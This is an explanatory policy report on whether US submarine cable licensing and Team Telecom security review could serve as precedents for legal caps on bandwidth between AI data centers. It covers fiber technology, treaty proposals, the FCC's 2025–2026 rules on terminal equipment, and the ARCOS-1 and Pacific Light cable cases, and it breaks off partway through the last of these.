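# Telecom Licensing and Submarine Cable Security Review as Precedents for Rules on Links Between AI Data Centers

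## Links between AI data centers and what a limit on them would require

An interconnect cap is a legal limit on the data rate between separate AI data centers. Researchers have proposed several kinds of interconnect limit to control how large an AI model anyone can train. A cap would be new, but governments have long regulated the communications links it would apply to. They license the submarine cables that land on their shores, review who owns each cable and where it runs, attach conditions to the license and collect reports on capacity. In the United States, the telecom regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), issues the licenses, and a committee of security agencies, informally called Team Telecom, reviews foreign participation in them.

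How well those controls would suit a link between two AI data centers depends on what the link consists of, who controls it and what it carries.

### How fiber joins two data centers

Distant data centers exchange data mostly over optical fiber, a strand of glass that carries pulses of laser light. Equipment at one end converts electrical signals into light, and equipment at the other end converts them back. The equipment can send many colors of light down one strand at once, each carrying a separate stream of data. The link's bit rate is the total across these streams, measured in gigabits per second (Gbit/s, billions of bits) or terabits per second (Tbit/s, trillions). On a submarine cable, the equipment at the ends is called submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE). It may sit in a data center far inland, so a license for only the cable and its landing point may not cover it.

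The glass in a fiber sets only a loose limit on its data rate. Network builders usually lay more fiber than they need at first. Fiber with no equipment attached carries no light and is called dark fiber, and its capacity will depend on the equipment someone later attaches. Lit capacity is the data rate that the equipment now attached can carry. An operator can often multiply the lit capacity of an old fiber by replacing the equipment at its two ends, without laying new cable. A map of cables therefore shows a regulator where data could flow but gives little idea of how much.

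A company can connect two sites by laying its own fiber, which is slow and expensive. It can also rent dark fiber and attach its own equipment, or lease capacity, say 400 Gbit/s, on fiber that another firm has already lit. A firm that leases out capacity knows the data rate because that is what it sells, but a firm that rents out dark fiber doesn't need to know what its customer runs over it.

Long-term deals are often indefeasible rights of use (IRUs), contracts of perhaps 10 to 20 years that give the buyer exclusive use of a fiber, or of part of its capacity, but not ownership of the cable. A register of cable owners would therefore omit many of the companies that control the capacity.

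Telecom law also distinguishes common carriers from private networks. Regulators supervise common carriers because they offer transmission to the public on general terms. A private network carries only its operator's traffic. A cloud company that rents dark fiber between its own data centers runs a private network, even if the fiber crosses a continent, and rules written for carriers may not apply to it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites analysis that the largest cloud companies could synchronize distant sites over the vast amount of dark fiber in the United States.

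### Why the links matter for AI governance

Many proposals to restrict AI training would do so by regulating chips and data centers. Large data centers are hard to hide, and a rule can limit how many chips one site holds. Such a rule is much less effective if several sites, each under the limit, can train one model together over fast links. In data parallelism, the usual method, each site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the training data. The sites then combine their results so that all the copies stay identical.

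AI companies already train models across more than one data center. Kryś and colleagues name OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the companies have not published the distances. They do this mainly to get enough electricity. The largest training runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is hard to obtain in one place. Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleAcross*, also cite limits on cooling, limits on how densely a building can hold chips, and laws that keep data inside a country. A cap would therefore restrict ordinary engineering practice, and the companies it bound would have sound commercial reasons to want the fast links.

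The amount of data involved is easy to work out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, take the example of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. At each step of training, the system computes a gradient for every parameter, which gives the direction and size of the next adjustment. With two bytes for each gradient, one full set comes to:

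671 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 terabytes ≈ 10.7 terabits

Suppose each site adds up its own gradients and the two sites swap totals every 10 seconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider 10 seconds a reasonable order of magnitude for a step, though real step times vary widely. Each site must then send 10.7 terabits in 10 seconds, or about 1.07 Tbit/s, and receive data at the same rate. (Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figure, 2.6 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, adds the two directions together.) Over a 25 Gbit/s link, one exchange takes about 430 seconds. If the chips waited for each exchange, a training run planned for three months would last more than ten years.

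Answering users' questions, which engineers call inference, needs far less bandwidth than training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 chips running the same model needs about 1.4 megabytes per second for its text, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what training needs. The idea is attractive because a limit set between these two rates would block large-scale training without cutting off service to users.

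The gap is much narrower for whole data centers, though, because text traffic grows with the number of chips, while a combined set of gradients stays the same size however many chips produced it. At the same rate per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would send about 16 Gbit/s of text, and its gradient exchange with a second site would still need 1.07 Tbit/s, less than 70 times as much. Much of the text goes to users and not to another AI data center, so a carefully worded cap could exclude it. Backups, video and copies of the model would still need bandwidth. One copy of this model, at two bytes per parameter, is as large as one set of gradients and takes the same seven minutes at 25 Gbit/s, which is tolerable for an occasional transfer.

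Distance matters too. Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, work at the fiber manufacturer Corning and simulated training across two data centers with up to 8,192 chips in total. They split the time that a message takes into two parts:

time = message size ÷ bandwidth + distance ÷ signal speed

A signal in ordinary fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. At 800 Gbit/s, a 100-megabyte message takes 1 millisecond to send and another 5 to cross 1,000 kilometers, so a faster line hardly helps. When Papavasileiou and colleagues doubled the rate from 800 Gbit/s to 1.6 Tbit/s in a 256-chip version of their simulation, their measure of efficiency improved by at most 0.66%. Sites less than 10 kilometers apart lost almost no efficiency. At 1,000 kilometers, training a 175-billion-parameter model on Nvidia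 H100 chips took about 26 times as long as at 0.3 kilometers. They simulated only one way of scheduling the data exchange, so the factor of 26 will not hold for every training run.

A cap of several hundred gigabits per second might change little on a long route, because delay already causes most of the slowdown there. At 25 Gbit/s, the same message takes 32 milliseconds to send, and the bit rate again becomes the main obstacle. The simulation results also favor distances of 10 to 100 kilometers. Two sites that close together are usually in the same country, where no submarine cable license applies.

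Training methods that need less communication weaken any limit on links between AI data centers. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this about their own proposal in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*.

### Who has proposed limits, and in what form

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, five of which include restrictions on bandwidth or latency (signal delay). These five were not all developed independently. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute co-wrote three of them, and Al Ramiah and colleagues drew most of their mechanisms from one of those three.

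Sarbakysh and Moskvin, whose project Scher supervised, trace the idea to Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues described a "fixed set", a small group of chips with fast links to one another and no easy way to network with other chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, gave the example of 128 chips with very little bandwidth to the outside, enough to carry text for users but too little to carry training gradients.

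Al Ramiah and colleagues frame the same idea as regulation. National or international regulators would set a maximum bandwidth between chips or a maximum cluster size. Chipmakers could build the limit into the hardware, which would take years, or data centers could meet it sooner with slow cables and physical gaps between groups of chips. Inspectors would check the cabling.

*How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre's chapter in *Keep the Future Human*, describes a different kind of limit, in which each chip would hold a list of the chips it may connect to and the hardware would refuse all others. This resembles a license more than a speed limit, because it restricts which chips may connect but not how fast they exchange data.

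The US has already set a legal threshold for interconnect speed, but for products rather than for lines between data centers. The 2022 chip export controls combined a measure of processing power with a threshold for interconnect speed, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls from the think tank CSIS. Some companies complied with the letter of the rules by staying just under the thresholds, and an interconnect cap with a single published number would invite the same response.

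The most detailed legal text is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published with a commentary. It contains a figure of 25 Gbit/s that a quick reader could take for a speed limit on links. The figure is in fact part of a definition. Article II defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips count as networked into one cluster if they meet any one of three tests:

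- They are in the same physical location.
- "The sum of bandwidth between distinct hosts/chassis", meaning between separate machines, is greater than 25 Gbit/s.
- They "are networked to perform workloads together".

If two offices in different cities have ten H100s each, a 40 Gbit/s link between them makes one cluster of 20, and the owner must move the chips into a declared facility under monitoring. With a 10 Gbit/s link, they remain two small groups outside the rule unless they run a job together, in which case the third test applies at any speed. Link speed makes no difference for two large data centers because each is already a covered cluster. The definition would let their owner join them at 100 Tbit/s.

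According to the commentary, the threshold is 25 Gbit/s because that is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. Scher and colleagues also wanted a threshold low enough to make it hard to spread training over many small, unmonitored groups of chips. They describe the numbers in the draft as best guesses.

Two other provisions come closer to regulating links. Article V requires each country to submit a register of its covered clusters, including their "associated interconnects", within 120 days and to update it at least every 90 days. Article VII lets the coalition's technical body restrict bandwidth and latency between chips, or between chips and their data center network, so that inspectors can tell permitted inference from prohibited training. None of these clauses caps a long-haul line between two data centers. The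 draft relies on monitoring the chips at each site, and an interconnect cap would need a separate clause.

There is little experimental evidence so far. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a prototype on two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while text inference sent about 10 kilobytes per second and image generation peaked near 700. A limit of 1 megabyte per second separated training from inference, although loading a model onto the chips at the start also exceeded it. They call their own version "trivially spoofable" because the measuring software runs on the inspected company's computers. A limit of this kind can be tested with little equipment, but results from four chips in one cluster are weak evidence about a line between two cities.

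### Who uses the long-haul capacity

A cap on long-haul links would affect a fairly small group of companies. *Connecting the AI Revolution* (Mauldin, 2026), an analysis for the telecom research firm TeleGeography, reports that content and cloud companies accounted for 75% of used international capacity in 2025. These include Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, as well as AI platform companies and "neoclouds", newer firms that rent out AI chips. Mauldin forecasts that total used international bandwidth will grow by 24% a year from 2025 to 2035, doubling roughly every three years, and that the amount used by content and cloud companies will grow ninefold.

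These figures measure use, not ownership, so a company counted in them may own a share of the cable, hold an IRU or lease capacity. They cover only international routes, so they exclude a link between Virginia and Ohio. Mauldin also says nobody can separate AI traffic from the rest, which includes video, social media and ordinary cloud services. The 75% therefore shows who a regulator would have to deal with, but not how much data AI training moves.

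AI developers are becoming network operators. OpenAI and Anthropic still depend on the big cloud companies for global reach, but Mauldin reports that both are building private networks to join their most important data centers. Google already shifts computing work among data centers around the world according to where it has power and idle chips. A private network may have no carrier that sells capacity by the gigabit and could tell a regulator how much it sold.

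### The jobs a cap must do

To enforce an interconnect cap, an authority would first have to decide which buildings count as AI data centers, and then find every owned fiber, leased circuit and IRU that runs between them, including routes through a third site. It would also have to require permission for new links and for new equipment on existing ones, because upgrading the equipment at both ends can raise a link's bit rate many times over.

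A limit would next require a way to measure capacity. The regulator could count what the attached equipment can carry, which an inspector can check from the hardware, or record the traffic that actually flows. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on the uplink, the point where a data center's clusters connect to the outside world. A meter there would cover a whole site without touching individual chips, provided the site has no other outside connection.

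Ten links of 25 Gbit/s carry as much as one link of 250 Gbit/s, so a cap on each link would achieve little unless the authority also added up the links between each pair of sites. Scher and colleagues use a sum in their definition of a cluster. With three or more sites, a cap on the total for each pair may still be too loose, and the authority might need to cap the total for each site.

The authority would then have to detect breaches. Kryś and colleagues suggest that the volume of data leaving a group of chips, and the addresses it goes to, could reveal a training run split among several cloud providers. They expect this to be difficult unless the providers share information with one another. The authority would also have to punish breaches, either by imposing a fine large enough to matter to a company that spends billions of dollars on data centers or by ordering the operator to switch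 off the link.

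## Licensing the cable and the equipment that lights it

An authority enforcing an interconnect cap would need the power to refuse both new links and new equipment on existing ones. The US government has been able to refuse new submarine cables for more than a century. In June 2026 the FCC voted to also license the equipment at the ends of the cables, over the objections of Microsoft and several trade groups.

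### From Grant's conditions to the Act of 1921

In 1869 a French company was about to land a telegraph cable in Massachusetts. The French government had given it the exclusive right to run cables between France and the United States for 20 years, which kept American companies from landing cables in France. No US statute dealt with foreign cables, but President Ulysses Grant objected to the landing. He withdrew the objection only after the company renounced its monopoly and France accepted that American cables could land there on equal terms. In his annual message of December 1875, Grant told Congress that he had acted without legislation and asked it to consider the subject, but Congress passed no general law until 1921.

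In 1920 the American company Western Union was laying a cable from Barbados to Miami that would have connected the United States to a British company's line to Brazil. The British company had exclusive rights in Brazil, which kept American rivals out. President Woodrow Wilson's administration refused permission for the landing and sent Navy ships to stop the work. The government then asked a federal court in New York to block the landing, but the court declined because no act of Congress had given the President the power to stop it.

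In May 1921, Congress gave the President the power to license submarine cables through the Cable Landing License Act. Under the Act, nobody may "land or operate" a submarine cable that connects the United States with a foreign country, or one part of the United States with another, without a written license from the President. Cables that lie wholly within the continental United States are exempt.

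After notice and a hearing, the President may withhold or revoke a license if doing so would help secure landing rights abroad, protect American interests in foreign countries, or promote the security of the United States. The landing-rights ground codifies Grant's bargain, but the FCC now relies mostly on the security ground. The President may also attach terms to a license to assure "just and reasonable rates and service".

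In 1954 President Dwight Eisenhower delegated the licensing power to the FCC in Executive Order 10530. The FCC still needs the State Department's approval before it grants or revokes a license, and it may ask other agencies for advice.

### Who must hold a license

In August 2025 the FCC finished its *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures*, the first full rewrite of its cable rules in 25 years. A company needs a license if it controls a cable landing station in the United States, or if it owns or controls at least 5% of a cable and uses the cable's US end.

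The 5% threshold leaves out some large users. Suppose 24 companies each own one fiber pair in a cable with 24 pairs. (Each fiber usually carries light in one direction, so a link needs two.) If ownership is proportional to fiber, each company owns about 4.2% of the cable and needs no license for it. One modern pair can carry roughly 20 Tbit/s, nearly twenty times what the DeepSeek-R1 example needed to keep two training sites synchronized. The threshold also leaves out customers with an IRU, because they own no part of the cable.

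The 2025 order also defined a "submarine cable system" to cover every component up to and including the SLTE. The definition didn't by itself require the SLTE's owner to hold a license, but it laid the basis for such a requirement.

Much of the rest of the order concerns "foreign adversaries", a legal category that includes China and Russia. The FCC will presume that it should deny applications from companies that a foreign adversary controls. License holders may not sign an IRU or lease that would let such a company install, own or manage SLTE on a cable that lands in the United States. They must also certify that they have cyber and physical security plans, and make certifications about any equipment on the Covered List, the FCC's list of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security.

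License holders must also file exact routes. According to the FCC's *The Office of International Affairs Provides Filing Instructions for the Route Position List Submissions* (2026), holders of existing licenses had until September 8, 2026 to submit coordinates for the whole system, including the stations where the SLTE is located or operated. The FCC withholds the sensitive parts, including the SLTE's location, from the public. A regulator looking for links between data centers would want these filings because SLTE can be far inland, and ordinary cable maps show the route only as far as the shore.

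### How a customer can run its own link

SLTE matters more than it used to because companies now build and share cables differently. In the past, a single supplier usually provided the whole system, including the terminal equipment. The owner of an "open" cable lets each user choose its own terminal equipment. Ciena, which sells SLTE, describes recent cables in which each fiber pair has a different owner that upgrades on its own schedule.

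The FCC explained the consequences in *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), a draft it circulated on June 4, three weeks before the vote. A customer that takes an IRU for dark fiber pays up front, contributes to upkeep and repairs, and supplies its own SLTE. It monitors and routes its own traffic from its own operations center, and it can do all of this independently of the license holder.

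Users can also divide a fiber by color. Each user takes part of the spectrum, attaches its own SLTE and runs a "virtual fiber pair", so several companies may run separate links over the same fiber. A customer may resell some of its fiber or spectrum to another customer, which may install more equipment.

Before 2026, the FCC's licenses covered only the part of this chain near the top. *Industry Opposed to New Licensing for Subsea Cable Terminals*, an article from the trade news outlet Broadband Breakfast, quotes the agency as saying it had "incomplete information" about the number and identity of operators of submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE). The 2025 order therefore included a one-time survey that would require license holders to name everyone who owns or operates SLTE on their cables. The FCC had not carried out the survey when it circulated the draft ten months later.

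### The argument that lighting a fiber is operating the cable

The FCC can license SLTE only if the 1921 Act already covers it, since Congress has not amended the Act to mention such equipment. The Act doesn't define "operate", so the FCC's draft uses a 1921 Webster's definition, "to cause to perform certain work", as one would operate a machine. A submarine cable does no work until someone attaches SLTE, so whoever runs the SLTE causes the cable to perform, at least for the fiber or spectrum in question. In the FCC's view, that counts as operating a cable.

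The agency's second argument came from legislative history. Senator Frank Kellogg, who sponsored the Act, had introduced a similar bill in 1920 that required a license only to "land" a cable. The 1921 version added "operate", and a House committee recommended changing the bill's title to cover operation as well as landing. This is good evidence that operating a cable is a separate activity that needs its own permission. It's weaker evidence that operating a small part of a cable is enough to require a license, because in 1921 Congress was not debating customers with their own terminal equipment on somebody else's cable.

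The FCC also cited two court cases about fiber on land. In a 2012 case between Verizon and Pennsylvania's utility regulator, a federal appeals court agreed with the FCC that local telephone competitors "operate" a fiber-optic cable when they activate dark fiber with their own equipment. In 2009, a federal district court in Indiana held that operating a cable requires "some level of control or management" over it. Both courts were interpreting the same FCC regulation on competitors that keep equipment inside a telephone company's building, so neither ruling settles the meaning of the 1921 Act. The rulings may be more useful for a cap on links between data centers than for submarine cables, since they concern ordinary domestic fiber.

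The FCC's draft also treats a company as an operator if it owns submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE) and leases it to someone else, because the owner can still upgrade the equipment and, in an emergency, view, control or stop the traffic. A company that owns only the building where the SLTE sits has no such access, so a data center landlord would not need a license just for housing a tenant's equipment. It would need one if it controlled a landing station.

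The draft contains a fallback in case a court rejects this reading of "operate". The FCC would require cable license holders, whom it certainly can regulate, to track the SLTE on their cables and seek approval before letting anyone own or operate that equipment. The result would be much the same, but the license holders would be responsible for their customers.

A court might well be asked to choose between a very broad reading of the Act and a narrower one. The draft claims that the Act reaches anyone who performs any function relating to a cable, "material or otherwise". Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges interpret statutes for themselves and no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading. The narrower claim, that a company running its own link from end to end counts as operating it, looks much easier to defend.

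### The blanket license and its duties

All three commissioners approved the order (FCC 26-42) on June 25, 2026, according to the FCC (2026) release on the vote. A summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures*, confirms that the final order keeps the draft's blanket license and its finding that the FCC has authority over SLTE. Other details of the draft may have changed before the vote.

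A blanket license, which an agency grants by rule to everyone in a class, covers companies that own or operate submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE) on a cable landing in the United States and don't already have a license. These companies don't have to apply. The State Department approved the arrangement for the whole class in a letter of May 6, 2026, so it doesn't review each company either.

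The Submarine Cable Coalition, an industry group that supported the blanket license, had asked for a separate category tied to the equipment. The FCC refused in its draft and made the permission an ordinary cable landing license. As a result, SLTE owners become license holders under the 1921 Act, and the FCC can later add to their conditions through rulemaking without creating a new kind of license.

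A company cannot get a blanket license if a foreign adversary controls it or if it fails the FCC's character standards for license holders. If such a company, or one on the Covered List, already runs SLTE when the rules start, the draft requires an annual report on that equipment. The FCC refused to exempt SLTE on domestic cables, such as those between the mainland and Hawaii, because a foreign adversary could control equipment on those cables too. It also refused to exempt a class of "trusted" American companies, at least until it has the results of its survey.

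License holders in the new class have lighter duties than full license holders. They must obey the FCC's rules, report their capacity every year, and write and maintain plans for managing cyber and physical security risks. The draft postpones any requirement to get approval before selling the SLTE or the company that owns it. It also doesn't subject SLTE owners to the 2025 ban on deals that let an adversary-controlled company install SLTE. An SLTE owner could therefore lease spectrum to such a company without breaking that condition, although the company would have no blanket license to light it.

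The 2026 order also tightened the rules for cables. For new licenses, the draft bars SLTE and other principal equipment made by companies under a foreign adversary's control. It restricts outside service providers on similar grounds and forbids leases and IRUs with Covered List companies, including those made by customers further down the chain. Applicants who meet ten security standards can skip the usual referral to Team Telecom.

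Few of these provisions took effect immediately. The FCC's (2026) final rule, Federal Register document 2026-15123, has an effective date of September 25, 2026, but it lists more than a dozen exceptions as "delayed indefinitely", including section 1.70003, which requires SLTE owners to be licensed. The provisions that took effect in September were mostly definitions and minor corrections.

The reason is that the White House budget office must first review any new demands for information, according to a notice of the same day, the FCC's *Office of International Affairs Announces the Effective Date for Certain Submarine Cable Rules* (2026). The FCC will announce a date after that review, but the notice gave none. The last of the rules from August 2025 took effect on July 8, 2026, eleven months after the vote. At the same pace, the duty to hold an SLTE license would begin around May 2027.

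### The case against licensing SLTE

Much of the opposition concerned the word "operate". Microsoft told the FCC that owning and operating SLTE "is not the equivalent of ownership and operation of the submarine cable itself", and the North American Submarine Cable Association, a trade group, used almost the same words. The International Connectivity Coalition, which represents companies that have invested heavily in submarine cables, argued that a customer's SLTE can affect only that customer's traffic because it is physically and logically separate from the rest of the cable. INCOMPAS, a trade group for competitive network companies, called such equipment an independent transmission facility.

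The FCC answered in its draft that the Act does not require control of the whole cable. It also quoted the Department of Homeland Security, which said that SLTE owners "can install equipment that may affect a cable's operation". The FCC's main concern, though, was the customer's own link, so it didn't need to show that one customer can interfere with another. Team Telecom had warned that a company with its own SLTE could, without any review, be about as well connected to the United States as if it ran a whole cable. An interconnect cap would also regulate a company's own link, so the coalition's point about separation would be just as irrelevant there.

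Opponents also argued that the 2025 order had already dealt with the danger by banning deals that give SLTE to adversary-controlled companies. Crosslake Fiber, which owns and operates a submarine cable, added that the older deals that the ban didn't cover were few and would expire. The FCC replied that the ban binds license holders but not their customers, who can resell. Old deals may also take a long time to expire. Team Telecom warned that some IRUs last for the life of the cable.

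A third complaint was about paperwork. In its reply comments, INCOMPAS (2025) asked for clear rules tied to specific risks and for SLTE oversight that did not copy the framework for licensed cables. If the FCC had to act, INCOMPAS and Microsoft preferred a simple duty to notify the agency. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the President's adviser on telecom policy, recognized the security benefits of licensing but suggested exempting existing equipment, accepting notifications or creating a safe harbor for trusted vendors.

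The FCC's answer is the least convincing part of the draft. It said that a notification rule would be impractical to enforce, and that a blanket license is less of a burden because nobody has to apply. It also said that the blanket license would let it know of every company that installs SLTE. But because the license is automatic, the FCC will learn who holds one only from annual reports, and a company that doesn't know it has a license, or doesn't want to be noticed, may not file them. The survey could fill some of the gap by asking cable owners to name their customers, but it would miss companies that the owners don't know about, such as a customer's customer.

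In comments filed in August 2026, after the vote, the industry group INCOMPAS (2026) urged the FCC to add no more SLTE requirements until it had completed the survey, and to clarify whom the blanket license covers in the meantime. The group also asked the agency not to make cable owners police their customers' compliance, which is roughly what the FCC's fallback would do if the agency lost in court.

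Licensing everyone first gives the agency authority over companies it hasn't yet identified, and it can investigate them as they come to light. A notification or registration rule gives the agency a list of companies but less power over them. An interconnect cap would need both the authority and the list, because a regulator can't add up the links between two data centers if it doesn't know about all of them.

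### Anthropic's letter and the supporters

Homeland Security called the blanket license a "good step". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued that every company with a significant part in running a cable should fall under the FCC's rules. After the vote, it wrote in an August 2026 comment that the expansion to SLTE was only partial and that several gaps remained (Foundation for Defense of Democracies, 2026).

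The AI developer Anthropic also supported licensing in a letter of January 22, 2026. According to the letter, as the FCC quotes it in the draft, a hostile owner of SLTE or fiber could disrupt AI workloads by cutting off service, powering down equipment, or slowing or rerouting traffic just enough that the work fails while the link appears to be running. Anthropic wanted SLTE license holders to meet further requirements aimed at outside service providers under hostile control.

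According to the letter, encryption solves only part of the problem. Data centers commonly use link-layer encryption, which protects data between the SLTEs at either end of the link. Whoever runs the SLTE may therefore be able to read the data before encryption or after decryption, and may get hold of the keys. A company can avoid this by encrypting its data before it reaches the SLTE, but the operator can still slow the link or switch it off.

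The International Connectivity Coalition criticized the filing in a May 27 letter. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Gets Subsea Cable Security Wrong, Coalition Tells FCC* (2026) reports that the coalition accused Anthropic of technical errors and of misunderstanding both the weak points of submarine cables and the rules that already protect them. Eight days later, the FCC's draft still relied on Anthropic's list of threats.

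The coalition's earlier comments suggest that the two sides are addressing different risks. If each customer's equipment is separate, a hostile SLTE operator can't easily damage its neighbors on the cable. But this separation doesn't protect the operator's own customers, who send their data through its equipment. An AI company therefore faces this threat if it leases capacity, but not if it lights its own fiber.

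Anthropic warned that an SLTE operator could quietly hold traffic below the rate that an AI workload needs. An operator that can do this can also hold traffic below a legal limit, so the FCC has chosen to license the party that would be physically able to comply with an interconnect cap. Anthropic could one day be such a party, since it is building a private network between its main data centers and would need the license if it lit fiber on a submarine cable to the United States.

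### Who the license reaches

The table compares how the two licensing rules apply to different ways of getting a link. It assumes that the company doesn't control a US landing station and isn't excluded from the blanket license, and that the SLTE rule has taken effect.

| How the company gets its link | Needs a license as an owner of the cable? | Needs a license for SLTE? |
|---|---|---|
| Owns 5% or more of the cable and uses the US end | Yes | Already has one |
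| Owns less than 5% and attaches its own SLTE | No | Yes |
| Holds an IRU for dark fiber and attaches its own SLTE | No | Yes |
| Rents part of a fiber's spectrum and attaches its own SLTE | No | Yes |
| Leases a data rate, such as 400 Gbit/s, on equipment that another company owns and runs | No | No, but the equipment's owner does |
| Houses another company's SLTE in its data center | No | No |

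Every working link in the table has a license holder at the US end who controls the equipment that sets its capacity. For an interconnect cap, it is better to place a duty on this license holder than on the cable's owners, because many companies may share ownership of a cable, while a link's capacity depends on the equipment at its ends. Private networks are also covered, since the FCC notes in the draft that the Act doesn't distinguish between common carriers and companies that carry only their own traffic.

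The license is less precise about where a link goes. The licensed system ends at the SLTE, which may be inside an AI data center or in a landing station on the coast. If it is in a landing station, the fiber from there to the data center is a separate link on land. Two companies could therefore send the same amount of data between the same two buildings, and the license would cover the whole route for one but only part of it for the other. A cap would need a definition of a link that extends to the data center, wherever the owner puts the SLTE.

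The Act's exemption for the continental United States is a harder limit. A company would need a license to light fiber under the Atlantic, but not to use the same kind of equipment between Virginia and Ohio. Although the FCC's reasoning about who "operates" a fiber applies equally well to both, the 1921 Act gives it power to license only the undersea link.

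## Security review of owners and routes, and the conditions it attaches

The FCC grants its blanket license for SLTE to a whole class of companies without examining any of them. When a company applies to land a new cable in the United States, or to add a landing to an existing one, the FCC usually sends the application to Team Telecom, the committee of security agencies, for a much closer review. The committee may advise the FCC to refuse the license, or to grant it only with a mitigation agreement, a contract between the applicant and the agencies. The agencies already use these contracts to control where some links may go and how quickly an operator must be able to shut them off.

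### From application to recommendation

For years the Departments of Justice, Defense and Homeland Security advised the FCC through an informal group called Team Telecom. Executive Order 13913, which President Donald Trump signed on April 4, 2020, made the group a formal committee with set procedures, though people still call it Team Telecom. The Attorney General chairs the committee, and other officials, such as the Secretaries of State and Commerce, advise it. The committee looks for risks that foreign participation in American telecommunications poses to national security and law enforcement.

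The FCC typically refers an application to the reviewing agencies if foreign investors hold 10% or more of the applicant, according to the law firm Taft's *Team Telecom's Laser-Sharp Focus on China*. The agencies can also ask to see applications with less foreign ownership or none. They explain in NTIA's *Reply Comments of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, a 2025 filing to the FCC, that an American-owned cable may still worry them if, for example, an outside contractor has access to its equipment.

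The applicant answers a fixed list of "standard questions" and, according to an FCC paperwork filing (2024), sends the answers directly to the committee. The committee may ask follow-up questions tailored to the case. The review period doesn't start until the committee considers the answers complete, according to *Submarine cables are fundamental to maintaining US tech leadership* (2026), a report by the consultancy Analysys Mason that the International Connectivity Coalition commissioned. The committee then has 120 days for an initial review, and it can finish there if its standard conditions would deal with the risks. Otherwise it begins a 90-day secondary assessment. The two periods total 210 days, but there is no limit on how long the questions can take beforehand.

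The committee can tell the FCC that it has no objection, advise granting the license on condition that the applicant complies with a mitigation agreement, or advise denial because no agreement would reduce the risk enough. Team Telecom's *Recommendation of the Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation* explains that the committee must consult its advisers before it advises denial, and that they have 21 days to object. The FCC makes the final decision, with the State Department's approval, but it defers to the agencies' expertise on security. The committee may also review an existing license for new risks at any time, so an operator can't assume its original conditions will last for the life of the cable.

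### The ARCOS-1 branch to Cuba

ARCOS-1 is a private cable that connects the United States with 14 countries in the Caribbean, Central America and South America. In 1999 its builders left a branching unit, a junction on the seabed, about 56 kilometers off Cuba. In June 2018 the license holders asked the FCC for permission to use it for a new branch to Cojimar, on the Cuban coast. Under the plan in ARCOS-1 USA's *Application for a Modification to Cable Landing License* (2018), Cuba's state telecom monopoly, ETECSA, would provide the landing station and acquire an indefeasible right of use (IRU) for some of the branch's capacity. The applicants' parent company in Barbados would own the branch together with other members of the cable's consortium.

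The applicants argued that no modern cable directly connected the United States and Cuba, so calls and messages between relatives generally went through third countries. From 2009 the Treasury Department loosened its sanctions to allow telecom links with Cuba, and in 2016 the FCC took Cuba off a list of excluded destinations. The applicants nevertheless withdrew their request in October 2020, according to a Department of Justice letter (2020), and filed a new one in September 2021.

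In November 2022, Team Telecom advised the FCC to deny the second application, mainly because ETECSA would own the landing station in Cuba and operate the branch from there, so the Cuban government could collect everything that crossed it. Team Telecom cited the loss of WhatsApp, YouTube and other platforms on ETECSA's network during protests in 2020 and 2021 as evidence that the company serves the government's aims.

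The agencies also worried that traffic unrelated to Cuba could end up on the Cuban branch. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach, and a false or mistaken announcement can divert other people's traffic. China Telecom's American subsidiary, for example, misrouted US traffic to China on numerous occasions between 2010 and 2019. Traffic might also move onto the Cuban branch if another cable to Latin America broke. Cuba could share whatever it collected with China or Russia.

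The argument about diverted traffic is the stronger of the two. Messages to people in Cuba end up on ETECSA's network whichever cable they take, so a direct cable would expose them less than the agencies imply. Outsiders can't easily judge how much other traffic would cross the branch, and part of the agencies' case is in a classified annex.

Team Telecom concluded that a mitigation agreement would not help because ETECSA "could not be a trusted party" to one. ETECSA would still have run the Cuban end, whatever the applicants promised about the American end.

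The FCC never ruled on the advice. On December 1, 2022, it sent the application to the State Department for a ten-day review, according to the FCC's *Non-Streamlined Submarine Cable Landing License Applications* (2022). The applicants withdrew on December 16, FCC chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel (2022) told Senator Marco Rubio in a letter. The agencies' objection was enough to end the project, but the FCC issued no ruling that a later applicant could rely on or challenge in court. In its 2025 rules, the FCC adopted a general presumption against new landings in foreign adversary countries, including Cuba.

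### The Pacific Light cable without Hong Kong

In 2017, subsidiaries of Google and Facebook (now Meta) applied to land the Pacific Light Cable Network, which would connect Los Angeles with Hong Kong, Taiwan and the Philippines. Their partner was Pacific Light Data, a Hong Kong company whose parent, Dr. Peng Group, was China's fourth-largest telecom provider. The FCC let the three companies build and test the American part of the cable while the agencies reviewed it.

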